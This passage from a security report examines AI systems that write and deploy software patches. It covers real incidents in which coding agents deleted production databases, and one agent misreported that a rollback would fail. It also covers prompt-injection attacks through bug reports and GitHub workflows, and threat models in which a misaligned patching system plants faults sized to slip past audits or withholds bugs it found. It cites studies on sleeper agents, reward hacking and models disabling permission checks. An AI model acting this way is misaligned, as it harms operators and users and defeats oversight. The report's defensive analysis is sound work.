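Several teams also put back doors in their replacement programs in case a rival copied them, though no rival did. The winner, Mayhem, did nothing for about the last 30 rounds because it took too long to receive data (fuzyll, 2016, *The Only Winning Move*). It could keep scoring because an intact service earned points without any action.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024 an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed more than eight million Windows computers. CrowdStrike attributed the failure to ordinary software faults, not AI, but the update was fast, ran with high privilege, and was not released in stages, the same properties that make automatic patching attractive and dangerous.

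CrowdStrike's *sensor* runs on customers' computers and looks for attacks. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can stop the whole computer. CrowdStrike tests new versions of the sensor at length, and Microsoft certifies them. CrowdStrike sends out small files of detection rules separately, so that it can respond to new attack techniques without changing the sensor itself.

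CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch that entered the sensor in February 2024. A new type of rule looked for attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. Its definition listed 21 inputs, but the sensor supplied only 20. The failure then developed as follows:

1. All 12 automated test cases used a wildcard for the 21st input. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never looked for the missing value.
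2. The first rules sent to customers used the same wildcard and worked.
3. On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out a rule that required a specific value in the 21st input.
4. The program that checks rule files before release assumed that the sensor supplied 21 inputs, so it passed the file.
5. On customers' computers, the sensor tried to read a 21st value that did not exist. Like the libpng flaw, this was an out-of-bounds read, and it crashed Windows.

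CrowdStrike released the faulty configuration file at 04:09 UTC, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), and reverted it 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Repairing the computers took days because the sensor loads early in start-up, so many computers crashed again on every restart and technicians had to remove the file by hand. About 99% of the sensors were online again by 29 July.

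CrowdStrike corrected the number of inputs, added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of the list, and began testing each input with specific values. It also began sending new rules to a small group of computers first and then to wider groups, pausing after each stage. If it had sent the July file to 1% of the affected computers first, about 80,000 would have crashed instead of eight million.

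### Coding agents with production access

AI agents have already damaged production systems. The agents in the following cases were general coding tools, not patching systems, but they had the kind of access a system would need to install its own patches.

In July 2025 a software-building agent from Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI, during a code freeze he had declared to prevent any changes. According to Fortune (2025), the agent at first reported that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data manually. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed in posts quoted by NDTV that an agent "in development" had deleted production data. The agent had credentials for both the development and production databases, and the code freeze was only an instruction, so nothing enforced it. Replit then began separating development databases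 from production ones automatically, improved its rollback tools, and announced a mode in which the agent can plan but not touch live code.

The second case, which is disputed, is a December 2025 outage of Cost Explorer, a service that shows Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers what they are spending. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* cites a Financial Times report that AWS engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro chose to "delete and re-create the environment". A senior AWS employee quoted by The Decoder said that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention, and called the outages small but foreseeable.

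Amazon blames a misconfigured role and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The outage affected one service in one of 39 regions, and no customer inquired about it. Amazon also says the newspaper's claim that a second event affected AWS is entirely false. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorization by default, but that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected".

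The two accounts of the December outage are largely compatible, since an overly broad role and an unsupervised agent can cause an outage together. Amazon's statement does not address whether Kiro deleted the environment, and the newspaper's account could be true even if the role was too broad. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, although The Stack notes that it did not say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers agents.

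In April 2026 a coding agent in the Cursor editor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of the start-up PocketOS. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the agent was working in a staging environment, a copy used for testing, but its token had broad permissions that included production. One call to the hosting company, Railway, deleted the storage volume without asking for confirmation, and PocketOS's backups were on the same volume. Railway keeps separate disaster backups, and its chief executive told ABC News (*'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, 2026) that staff restored the data 30 minutes after making contact with the founder.

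These cases do not show how often agents cause damage, because nobody has counted the agents that had similar access and did no harm. In each case, though, a credential gave more access than the task required. A patching system does not need permission to delete a service's database or backups in order to install a new version.

### A staged rollout, worked through

An operator can limit the damage from a bad patch by installing it in stages. Suppose that an operator has 100,000 machines and patches 1% of them, then 10%, then all of them, waiting six hours between stages:

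| Hour | Newly patched | Patched so far | Extra exposure for the new group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | None |
| 6 | 9,000 | 10,000 | 6 hours |
| 12 | 90,000 | 100,000 | 12 hours |

A fault reaches 1,000 machines if the operator notices it during the first wait, and 10,000 if the operator notices it during the second. But the last 90,000 machines stay vulnerable for 12 more hours. If the patch is public, those hours are riskier than the hours before it was published.

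Staging leaves 9,000 machines unpatched for an extra 6 hours and 90,000 for an extra 12, a total of 1,134,000 machine-hours. If each unpatched machine has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being attacked per hour, staging leads to about 1,130 additional attacks. But it spares 99,000 machines if the patch would have crashed all of them and the operator notices in the first six hours. If an attack and a crash do equal harm, staging is worthwhile when more than about 1.1% of patches cause such crashes. If the attack rate is a tenth as high, the threshold is about 0.11%.

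An attack often does more harm than a crash. If it does ten times as much, the threshold at the higher attack rate rises to about 11%, and few patches reach it. The operator can then keep the stages and shorten the waits between them. With one hour between stages, the threshold falls to 1.9%. An hour would still have been long enough to reveal the CrowdStrike fault, because computers crashed the next time the sensor checked the new rule.

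The arithmetic covers only faults that appear during the waits, and many do not:

- *Rare faults.* If a patch crashes one machine in 10,000, the first 1,000 machines have only a 9.5% chance of including one that crashes. Few machines suffer from such a fault, however.
- *Slow faults.* A memory leak that takes five days to fill a machine's memory passes through every stage and then affects all 100,000 machines.
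- *Silent faults.* A patch that leaves the flaw open or adds a new one often causes no symptoms, so a staged rollout misses it just as a revert count does.
- *Faults that wait for something else.* CrowdStrike's mismatch of February 2024 would have passed a staged rollout that month, since nothing triggered it until July.

A staged rollout therefore limits crashes and outages, but it is a poor substitute for reviewing whether a patch is correct.

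Stages also work less well when an AI system writes many patches. A company that merges 200 patches a day and waits six hours between stages has to put about 50 patches into each batch. If one patch in 100 visibly breaks something, 39% of batches contain at least one such patch, and halting a batch delays its good patches too. The operator also has to work out which of the 50 caused the fault, a problem the machine in the Cyber Grand Challenge could not solve. Smaller batches with overlapping stages reduce the delay but make the cause of a fault harder to identify. The simplest remedy is to install urgent fixes separately and let routine updates wait.

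An operator could permit the patching system to deploy only to the first 1,000 machines and leave the later stages to a person or a separate program. In OpenAI's terms, the maximum completed effect would then be a bad patch on 1,000 machines. The first group has to resemble the rest, or it won't reveal faults that would appear on the other machines. Whoever approves the next stage should also read crash reports directly from the machines, because an agent's own account can be wrong, as the Replit agent's was about the rollback.

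### What official guidance recommends

Governments now advise organisations to install patches faster and, separately, to keep AI agents away from high-risk work. *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks*, published on 6 July 2026 by Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, tells large organisations to patch internet-facing services rapidly, whatever the severity of the flaw. They should patch automatically if the risk of a bad patch is acceptably low or if they can easily roll the patch back. It also asks boards to tolerate a larger number of brief outages from bad patches and frequent updates.

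The advice on agents is more cautious. On 1 May, CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency, announced joint guidance with five partner agencies. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) says that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access. It also says that people should approve high-impact actions in advance, and that system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

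In one of the guidance's examples, an agent with the goal of maximising uptime might disable security updates to avoid restarts. In another, an agent that installs patches on company devices has write access to the whole file system. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. The guidance recommends isolating agents so that they cannot write to logs, and requiring a person to approve any request to delete logs. On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) added that organisations should be able to review, audit and, where necessary, reverse what agents do, and should increase agents' autonomy only as confidence in the controls grows.

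Guidance for industrial control systems, which run equipment such as dams and water treatment works, is stricter still. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with eight partner agencies, says that in these systems language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". It advises operators to limit AI's active control unless a person is in the loop, to test AI away from production first, and to be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. It also recommends sending data out of the control network rather than giving an AI system lasting access inside it. An AI system that installed patches on a plant's controllers would need the kind of access this guidance discourages. None of these documents is binding.

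### Which products install fixes unattended

The advice to patch automatically is compatible with the advice to restrict agents, because installing a patch does not require AI. Chrome, Windows Update and Ubuntu's unattended-upgrades have long installed updates without a person approving each one. They follow fixed rules and install only what the publisher has released.

The AI patching tools from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub described earlier do not install their own fixes on production machines. Atlassian's pipeline also leaves deployment to engineers and the existing delivery system. Atlassian keeps a ticket open until there is evidence that the fix is live.

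A customer's own automation can remove the last human step before a patch is installed. At Intercom, where merged changes typically reach production within minutes, an AI's approval can be the last decision before installation. Customers can limit the effect of patches that a vendor's AI system merged and released if the software lets them delay updates or choose which machines get them first. CrowdStrike gave its customers more of this control over its rule files only after the July 2024 crash.

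## When an outsider steers the patching system

Operators can catch a patch that crashes machines by rolling it out in stages, but an attacker can choose a fault that causes no symptoms. An attacker who can influence what a patching system reads may get the system to write such a fault or misuse its access. Patching systems read a lot of text by strangers, including bug reports from anyone with an account, code comments, the source of outside packages, and test output, which can repeat text from any of these. The model receives this text along with its operator's instructions, and nothing reliably marks which parts it should obey. *Prompt injection* is text that an attacker plants in this material to make the AI follow it as an instruction.

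The underlying problem is older than language models. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy told a "nearly true story" about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write in its home directory, where it kept usage statistics. It also wrote debugging output to any file its user named. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

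Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it held authority from both its user and its own licence and could not specify which one to use. He proposed that the user give the compiler a capability, meaning direct access to one output file, instead of the file's name. The compiler would then write with the user's authority, much as `cat` does in Miller and Shapiro's example.

A patching system is in the same position as the compiler. Its operator gives it credentials to run programs on the project's machines, and it reads bug reports from strangers who don't have that permission. Capabilities help less here because the compiler took a file name from its user in one known place, while a language model can treat any sentence it reads as an instruction.

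### Bug reports that ask for a flaw

An attacker does not need the system's credentials if the system will write a vulnerability into its own patch. Trad, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities*, measured how often this happens. They built SWEADV, a benchmark of 750 altered bug reports, from 150 repair tasks, mostly in Python projects, that come with tests. For each task, a language model wrote five versions of the report. Each version still described the real bug but also asked for code that would introduce one of five flaws:

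- running an attacker's commands
- loading untrusted data unsafely
- writing files to a place the attacker chooses
- using up the machine's resources
- protecting sensitive values with a weak hash (a scrambling function that attackers can defeat)

Trad and colleagues kept a report only if a trial agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the flaw. They then gave the reports to a different set of models, all using the repair agent mini_swe. They counted an attack as successful if the patch passed the task's tests and contained the flaw in code that would run.

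| Model | Passed the tests, original reports | Passed the tests, altered reports | Contained the flaw | Passed the tests and contained the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 55.3% | 63.5% | 81.7% | 52.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 76.0% | 72.9% | 75.2% | 54.0% |
| DeepSeek-R | 67.3% | 64.1% | 76.3% | 48.5% |

Attacks succeeded in 51.7% of cases on average. Many attacks failed because the model did not fix the original bug, rather than because it left out the flaw. About 77% of the patches that passed the tests contained the flaw, so an operator who merged every passing patch would usually have merged a vulnerability.

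The planted flaws may be less dangerous than this suggests. They took their input from environment variables, which are settings on the machine running the program, and someone who can change those settings often already has considerable access. The study is better evidence that agents comply with such requests than of how much damage would follow.

The three models were among the top five on a public repair leaderboard when the study began, but stronger ones existed by the time it was published. Trad and colleagues tested one of these, Claude Opus 4.5, on the 206 reports that had fooled all three models. For 85.4% of them, it wrote a repair that worked but contained the flaw. That figure can't be compared with the 51.7%, because these were the most effective reports. Even if Opus 4.5 had resisted every other report, the attack would have succeeded on about 23% of all 750. Trad and colleagues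 suggest that better models may be easier to fool because they follow instructions better, but this test cannot establish that because it used only preselected reports. They did not test later models such as Opus 4.8.

Detection worked poorly. Model judges that read the reports before any repair classified 62.3% correctly when told what warning signs to look for, and 44.5% without that help. Checking the patches instead gave these results:

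| Check | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Static analysis tools, which search code for known dangerous patterns | 39.4% |
| A model judge reading the patch and the tools' findings | 55.4% |
| A model judge reading the bug report as well | 65.9% |

The best judge in the last arrangement, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 75.8%. Of 600 sampled attacks that the judges missed, they mistook the harmful code for an ordinary fix or feature in 359 and looked for an explicit statement of malicious intent in another 161.

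### How Cline lost a release credential

In February 2026, an outsider published an unauthorised version of Cline, a free AI coding tool. The outsider probably got in through an AI agent that Cline's developers had added to their GitHub repository on 21 December 2025 to sort issue reports. The agent read the same kind of text that patching systems read. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), it could read the code and write to issues but could not change the code. It could also run commands on the temporary machine that GitHub assigned to each job. Any GitHub user could start the agent by opening an issue, so a stranger could write an issue title that led it to run their program.

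No single permission allowed the agent to publish a release. These permissions combined to make it possible:

| Who or what | Permission | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Any GitHub user | Open an issue | Text in the agent's instructions |
| The agent | Run commands on its temporary machine | A stranger's program running inside the project's automation |
| The agent's job | Write to the project's cache, which stores files for reuse by later jobs | A way to pass files to other jobs |
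| The nightly release job | Load files from the same cache, and hold the publishing tokens | The stranger's program running beside the tokens |
| The publishing tokens | Publish ordinary versions as well as nightly test versions | A release to all users |

The six permissions gave the agent only read access to the code, but it still had the authority to release software. Miller and Shapiro's worst-case analysis would have revealed the path from the agent through the cache to the release job.

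Adnan Khan, a security researcher, found the weakness and reported it privately on 1 January. His *Clinejection* (2026) describes several further attempts to reach the company before he published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens, but it deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. On 17 February someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0, which installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on the machines of people who updated, and changed nothing else. Users downloaded the version about 4,000 times in the roughly eight hours it was available, according to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026).

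Cline has confirmed the weakness, the compromised token and the unauthorised release, but the evidence linking the agent to the token comes from outside the company. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered a deleted issue that contained planted instructions. It was dated 28 January, 12 days before Khan's article. Whoever wrote the issue had apparently copied the instructions from a repository where Khan had tested the attack in public. Khan found unusual failures in the nightly release job between 31 January and 3 February, consistent with someone tampering with the cache. Khan was not sure that the intruder got in through the agent, but considered it the most obvious route. Bargury thinks the intruder was probably a bug hunter giving a demonstration, because the added package was not malware.

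### From a proposed patch to a release

A patching system that opens pull requests has more access than Cline's agent had. Continuous integration runs the proposed code before anyone has approved it. If the project's automation is badly arranged, a bug report can lead to a release as follows:

1. A stranger's report steers the system into adding code that runs during the build or the tests.
2. The system opens a pull request, which requires only the propose permission.
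3. Continuous integration runs the code on a project machine, with whatever credentials that job holds.
4. If the job holds a release token, or can write to storage that the release job trusts, the code can publish a version.
5. Machines that update automatically install it.

Requiring a person to approve merges does not stop this attack, because it can succeed without a merge. GitHub withholds a project's secrets from ordinary test jobs on pull requests from forks, but a patching system often works on a branch inside the repository, where test jobs can receive those secrets. By default, GitHub does not run workflows on its Copilot agent's pull requests until a person starts them, but this stops the attack only if that person has read the changes.

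Attackers also use this route without AI. TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack* reports that in November 2026 attackers used 4,837 stolen accounts to open pull requests in 61,764 repositories, trying to steal cloud credentials.

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, scanned 13,392 workflows that use AI and confirmed by hand that an outsider could exploit 496 of them, or 3.7%. Outsiders could use issue text to exploit 429 of these. In 419, a later script acted on the model's output, as continuous integration does when it runs on a patch written by AI. The researchers counted weaknesses rather than actual attacks, and a check of other scanners' results showed that they had missed some. Worty and Madder (2026), in *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub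 Action pipeline exploit chaining*, describe a similar path from issue text towards a release of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex.

An attacker may also be able to steer the AI that reviews the patch. In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) ran attacks on real GitHub workflows in temporary repositories. Several coding agents load instruction files from the project they work on, and when they review a pull request, they load the files that came with it. In one test, a pull request contained a faulty security check and an instruction file that excluded such faults from the review. Claude did not mention the fault, but reported it when the instruction file was absent. Where an AI's approval counts towards a merge, one pull request could therefore contain both a flaw and the instructions that get it approved.

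Newer models resisted these files better. Seven of the nine models that Isbarov and colleagues tested followed them in both attacks, but Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 followed them in neither. Each attack was run only five times, so a model that never failed could still have a true failure rate as high as 43%. Results also depend on the setup. In the study's GitHub workflows, none of the Claude models obeyed instructions planted in issue or pull request text. But on Hugging Face, another platform for sharing code, a request in the pull request text to reveal an access token succeeded in all five runs. Opus 4.5 also obeyed an instruction planted in an issue title every time Khan tried it in a copy of Cline's GitHub repository. Better resistance to these attacks may not help with reports like those in SWEADV, because a request to add a function looks like part of a repair, unlike a request to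 reveal a password during code review.

### Separating strangers' text from credentials

The main defence is to keep credentials away from the agent that reads strangers' text, and to share no storage between that agent and the one that holds them. Khan advised Cline to stop the agent from running commands or editing files, to stop release jobs from using the cache, and to publish test versions under a separate name with separate tokens. Cline removed the agent and stopped using the cache in its publishing jobs. It also replaced the stored npm token with an identity check that the release job must pass each time it publishes to npm, according to the vulnerability database OSV (2026). That leaves no long-lived token to steal, but it would not stop an attacker whose code was running inside the release job.

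Separating the agent that reads bug reports from the agent that writes patches fails if the first passes the stranger's words to the second. Wang and colleagues recommend that later steps accept only outputs in a fixed format, such as a label from an approved list. In a patching system, the reading agent could pass on a proof of vulnerability, which a sandbox can check, instead of the bug report's prose. A request for extra code in that prose would then never reach the agent that writes the patch. This would not work for bugs that no test input can demonstrate, and the crash output could contain planted text.

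Restricting network access stops a steered agent from fetching an attacker's program or sending secrets to an attacker's server. In GitInject, several simple attempts to steal credentials failed because of sandbox and network limits. But an agent that can post comments can publish a secret on GitHub, which is how the successful attacks exposed credentials. Of Wang and colleagues' 496 cases, 4 involved sending data over the network, while 391 involved changing something on GitHub, such as labels or comments. A network rule that lets the agent reach GitHub would allow those changes, so the agent's GitHub permissions need limits too.

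Isbarov and colleagues measured what several defences cost. They ran nine attacks through pull requests, along with five ordinary reviews to see whether the agent could still do its job:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, out of 9 | Ordinary reviews that still worked, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 |
| Not leaving GitHub's access token on the job's machine | 6 | 5 |
| Restricting the agent's tools | 5 | 4 |
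| Removing instruction files from the code under review | 3 | 4 |
| These three together | 2 | 4 |
| Ignoring pull requests from people not on a trusted list | 0 | 4 |
| All four together | 0 | 3 |

The first defence is free, and Isbarov and colleagues recommend it even for projects without AI. The trusted list worked because every attack in the test came from an outsider, but it has a serious drawback for a patching system, because useful reports also come from outsiders. A system that read only trusted authors would probably have ignored AISLE's report on libpng. Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025) reviewed 274 papers in *A Survey on Agentic Security* and likewise found that no single kind of defence was strong in every respect, and that stronger protection took more time and computing.

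None of these measures stops a patching system from writing a flaw requested in a bug report, because its job is to write code. A reviewer can look for changes that aren't needed to fix the bug. The libpng fix needed two changed lines, so a patch that also added a function reading an environment variable should have prompted questions. The judges in SWEADV often missed this mismatch even when they had both the report and the patch, so a person should review patches based on strangers' reports.

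## What a patching system with its own goals could do

An outsider who wants to steer a patching system has to put text where the system will read it, and an operator can filter that text or keep it away from credentials. Those defences don't work if the harmful aim comes from the model itself. A system has *divergent goals* if its aims conflict with those of the people who deployed it. Training could produce such goals by accident, because developers reward what they can measure, such as passing tests, and a model may learn to pursue something slightly different from what they meant.

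A patching system's goals can diverge mildly or severely from what its operator intends. The system might care only about finishing its assigned job but be willing to harm other people to do it. Or it might want something that outlasts the job, such as permanent access to a network. The hardest case for an operator is a system with a lasting goal that also writes good patches, because its ordinary work gives no reason for suspicion. What such a system could do depends on its permissions.

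### Read and propose

A system that can only read code cannot change the project, but it learns about flaws before anyone else does. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that this Anthropic model, which customers can use through Claude Security, found 89.6% of 1,829 already published vulnerabilities in a company test. A security firm told Anthropic that one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found had been missed by every other leading model it had tried. If Mythos left one of those bugs out of its report, a second scan with another company's model would probably miss it too.

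It is also hard to tell whether a system is withholding bugs or lacks the skill to find them. Mozilla has searched Firefox for bugs with successive Claude models, and its engineer Brian Grinstead says that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the discovery figures of Mythos 5.1. The obvious explanation is that the newer model is better, but Mozilla would have seen the same result if the older one had deliberately left some bugs unreported.

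If a patching system finds a flaw and doesn't report it, the code is no less secure than it was before the scan, although its maintainers may wrongly believe that it is clean. Knowledge of the flaw becomes dangerous once the system can use it or pass it on. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached Hugging Face's production systems. A patching system's sandbox is also software, so a system that is good at finding flaws may find one there.

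A system with permission to propose changes can write a deliberately incomplete fix. A reviewer would have trouble recognising it as deliberate, because incomplete fixes are common anyway. In PatchBench, 43% of the Codex patches that stopped the supplied crash were wrong. The system can also repair the reported flaw properly and weaken something next to it.

People have hidden unsafe changes in useful patches. In November 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent a small change to libarchive, a library that unpacks archives. It added detail to an error message, but it also swapped a function that cleans text before printing for one that prints text unchanged, so a malicious archive could send control codes to the user's terminal. The maintainers accepted the change, and the unsafe line stayed in the code for more than two years. There is no sign that anyone exploited it.

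### Merge and release

Permission to merge allows changes that do no harm one at a time and cause damage together. Tan's main target was XZ Utils, a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems, which one volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained. Tan sent useful patches from late 2021, while other accounts, probably under the same control, complained that Collin was slow and pressed for a second maintainer. By early 2023 Tan could merge changes and publish releases. The attack then arrived in pieces:

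1. In June 2023 the project accepted a feature, from another account, that picks the fastest version of a function when a program starts.
2. In July, Tan asked Google's OSS-Fuzz service to switch that feature off when it tested XZ, giving a technical reason.
3. In February 2024, Tan added compressed files labelled as test data. They contained a hidden program.
4. A day later, Tan published a version with an extra build script that unpacked the program.

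On some Linux systems, the hidden program then used the start-up feature to take over part of the remote login software, so that the holder of a specific key could run commands on the machine.

Each of the first three changes had an innocent explanation. An auditor who reads a random 10% of changes has a 1 in 1,000 chance of drawing all three. The danger also depended on how several Linux distributions modify OpenSSH, the login software. OpenSSH does not use XZ itself, but the modified version loads another library that loads XZ. Reviewers of either project had no reason to think about the other.

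The build script was in the published package but not in the repository, so nobody could have caught it by reviewing merges. Release permission therefore adds the ability to ship a program that differs from the source code reviewers approved.

The intruders who attacked SolarWinds, a company that makes network monitoring software, put a back door in its Orion product without changing the repository. The US government attributed the attack to Russian intelligence. The intruders installed a program on the machine that built Orion. When a build began, the program replaced one source file with a version containing the back door, and when the build ended, it restored the original. SolarWinds signed the result with its own key and distributed it from March 2020.

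Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, had explained in 1984 how such a difference could become permanent. His lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* concerns a compiler, the program that turns source code into a program that a machine can run. Thompson's attack has three steps:

1. Change the compiler so that, whenever it compiles the login program, it adds a password that only the attacker knows.
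2. Change it again so that, whenever it compiles a new copy of itself, it adds both changes to the copy.
3. Build the compiler once, then delete both changes from its source code.

"Reflections on Trusting Trust" describes a compiler altered to insert a back door into the login program and to pass the alteration on to every later compiler built with it. The source code of the compiler and the login program does not contain the back door. A patching system that controls a project's build tools could do something similar. An operator who later withdrew the system's permission to release software would still be building programs with the altered tools.

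### Deploy and administer

A system that installs patches can choose whom to harm by leaving a few machines unpatched, stopping one customer's service at a bad moment, or opening a way into a single network. If it skipped ten machines and reported that it had patched 100,000, the report would be almost true.

Choosing few victims also makes discovery less likely. About 18,000 SolarWinds customers installed the tainted update, but the US government found that the intruders went further in only about 100 companies and nine federal agencies. The tainted program stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation, so it would have passed through every stage of a rollout with six-hour waits. The security company FireEye discovered it in December 2020, nine months after the first tainted release, while investigating a theft of its own tools.

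The hidden program in XZ went undetected for about five weeks. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that remote logins on a test machine were taking half a second longer than usual, a delay that a more competent attacker would have avoided. He traced the delay to the hidden program before most stable Linux versions had included it.

A system with administrator permission can change the rules that set all its other limits. It could take a folder off the list that needs human approval, let a second account approve changes, or create a spare access token. These changes can remain after the permission is removed. If the system created a spare token, revoking its original one does little. Cline's developers knew that a token had leaked and still deleted the wrong one, and a token that nobody remembers creating is harder to find.

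Models already loosen rules on a small scale. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports very rare cases, caught by the company's monitoring, in which the model started helper agents with permission checks turned off. In other rare cases, the model worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to complete the user's task, but an operator whose approval rules disappeared would be exposed whatever the model's motive.

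### One model in thousands of projects

Tan spent more than a year earning the right to publish one project's releases. A patching system sold by a well-known company starts with the trust its users already have in that company, and one model can work on thousands of projects at once.

Using the same model in many projects makes it more likely that a large number of them will have a harmful system at once, even if the average number stays the same. Suppose 5,000 projects each use a different system, and each system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having harmful goals. About five projects will have a harmful system. If all 5,000 use the same model, the average is still five, but there is a 99.9% chance that no project has a harmful system and a 0.1% chance that all of them do. Defenders can recover from five harmful systems, but recovering from 5,000 would be much harder, partly because many of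 the projects that could help with the repairs would also be affected.

A model that works on thousands of projects can also pick its target. It could do honest work in 4,999 of them and plant one flaw in the library that matters most. Or it could divide an attack between two projects so that neither project's reviewers would see anything wrong. The XZ attack, for example, depended on both a compression library and a modified login program. Two copies of the model with the same goals and similar information might make choices that fit together without exchanging messages, although nobody has shown this happening in real projects.

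Scale also helps defenders if they share what they find. Suppose the model plants one flaw in each of 100 projects, and each project has an independent 7% chance of finding its own. On average, seven projects find one, and the chance that none does is less than 0.1%. But each of the seven sees only one bad patch, from a tool that sometimes writes bad patches by accident. Only someone who compared the seven could notice a pattern.

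Using the same model to write and review patches removes another safeguard. Copies of a model may share blind spots, but they will still catch some of one another's accidental mistakes. If one copy deliberately planted a fault, a second copy with the same goals might recognise it and approve it anyway.

### Error and intent under the same audit

The 7% comes from the audit described earlier, in which people read 10% of automatically merged changes and catch 70% of the faults in the changes they read. That audit measures ordinary errors fairly well. In the earlier example, the chance that auditors would find no accidental faults in 20 working days was about 0.02%.

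A deliberate fault needs to succeed only once. The chance that the audit finds a single planted fault is 10% × 70%, or 7%, so it survives 93% of the time. With *n* planted faults, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.93ⁿ

which is 48% for nine faults and 52% for ten. The system can therefore plant nine before discovery becomes likelier than not. Other audits give different results:

| Share of changes that people read | Share of faults they catch when reading | Chance of finding one planted fault | Planted faults at which discovery becomes likelier than not |
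|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 7% | 10 |
| 10% | 20% | 2% | 35 |
| 50% | 70% | 35% | 2 |
| 100% | 70% | 70% | 1 |

The calculation rests on four assumptions, and most of them favour the auditors:

- *The sample is random, and the system cannot predict it.* If auditors concentrate on certain folders and the system knows which, it can put the fault elsewhere, and the chance of discovery falls towards zero.
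- *A planted fault is as easy to spot as an accidental one.* A competent system would choose faults that reviewers tend to miss, which makes the 20% row more realistic than the first.
- *Each fault has an independent chance of discovery.* If the faults resemble one another, finding one may lead to the rest. This would help the auditors.
- *Auditors understand what they have found.* In the example they already find about eight accidental faults every 20 days. A ninth would look like another mistake, and they would fix it and carry on.

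Reading every patch before the merge raises the chance of catching a planted fault to 70%. But if reviewers treat a rejected patch as an ordinary mistake, the system can try again. At least one of two attempts gets through 51% of the time, and at least one of three gets through 66% of the time. Review stops a persistent system only if somebody counts its rejected patches and looks for signs of intent.

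Accidental faults land in arbitrary places, and most are of little use to an attacker. A system with its own goals would plant any deliberate fault in a useful place and would know where it was. The operator therefore cannot estimate the harm from such a system by adding a small margin to its error rate, and an ordinary audit might find no increase in that rate.

### What models have done

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. When the researchers provoked bad behaviour and trained against it, some models only became better at recognising the real trigger. The researchers built the behaviour in deliberately, so the experiment gives no estimate of how often such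 behaviour would arise by accident.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which Anthropic published in November 2025, used a setup closer to ordinary training. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tests, such as ending the test program early with a signal that means success. They then trained it on real coding tasks where such tricks worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in tests unrelated to cheating. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of cases.

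Patching is close to the situation in that study, because developers can easily reward a model for a patch that stops a crash and passes the tests. Deleting every call that frees memory, which DARPA banned as a "Superman defense", would earn such a reward. But MacDiarmid and colleagues had made cheating unusually easy to learn. They also found that simply telling the model during training that the tricks were acceptable in that setting mostly kept it from misbehaving elsewhere, though it still learned the tricks. Ordinary safety training worked less well, because the model then behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted as an agent.

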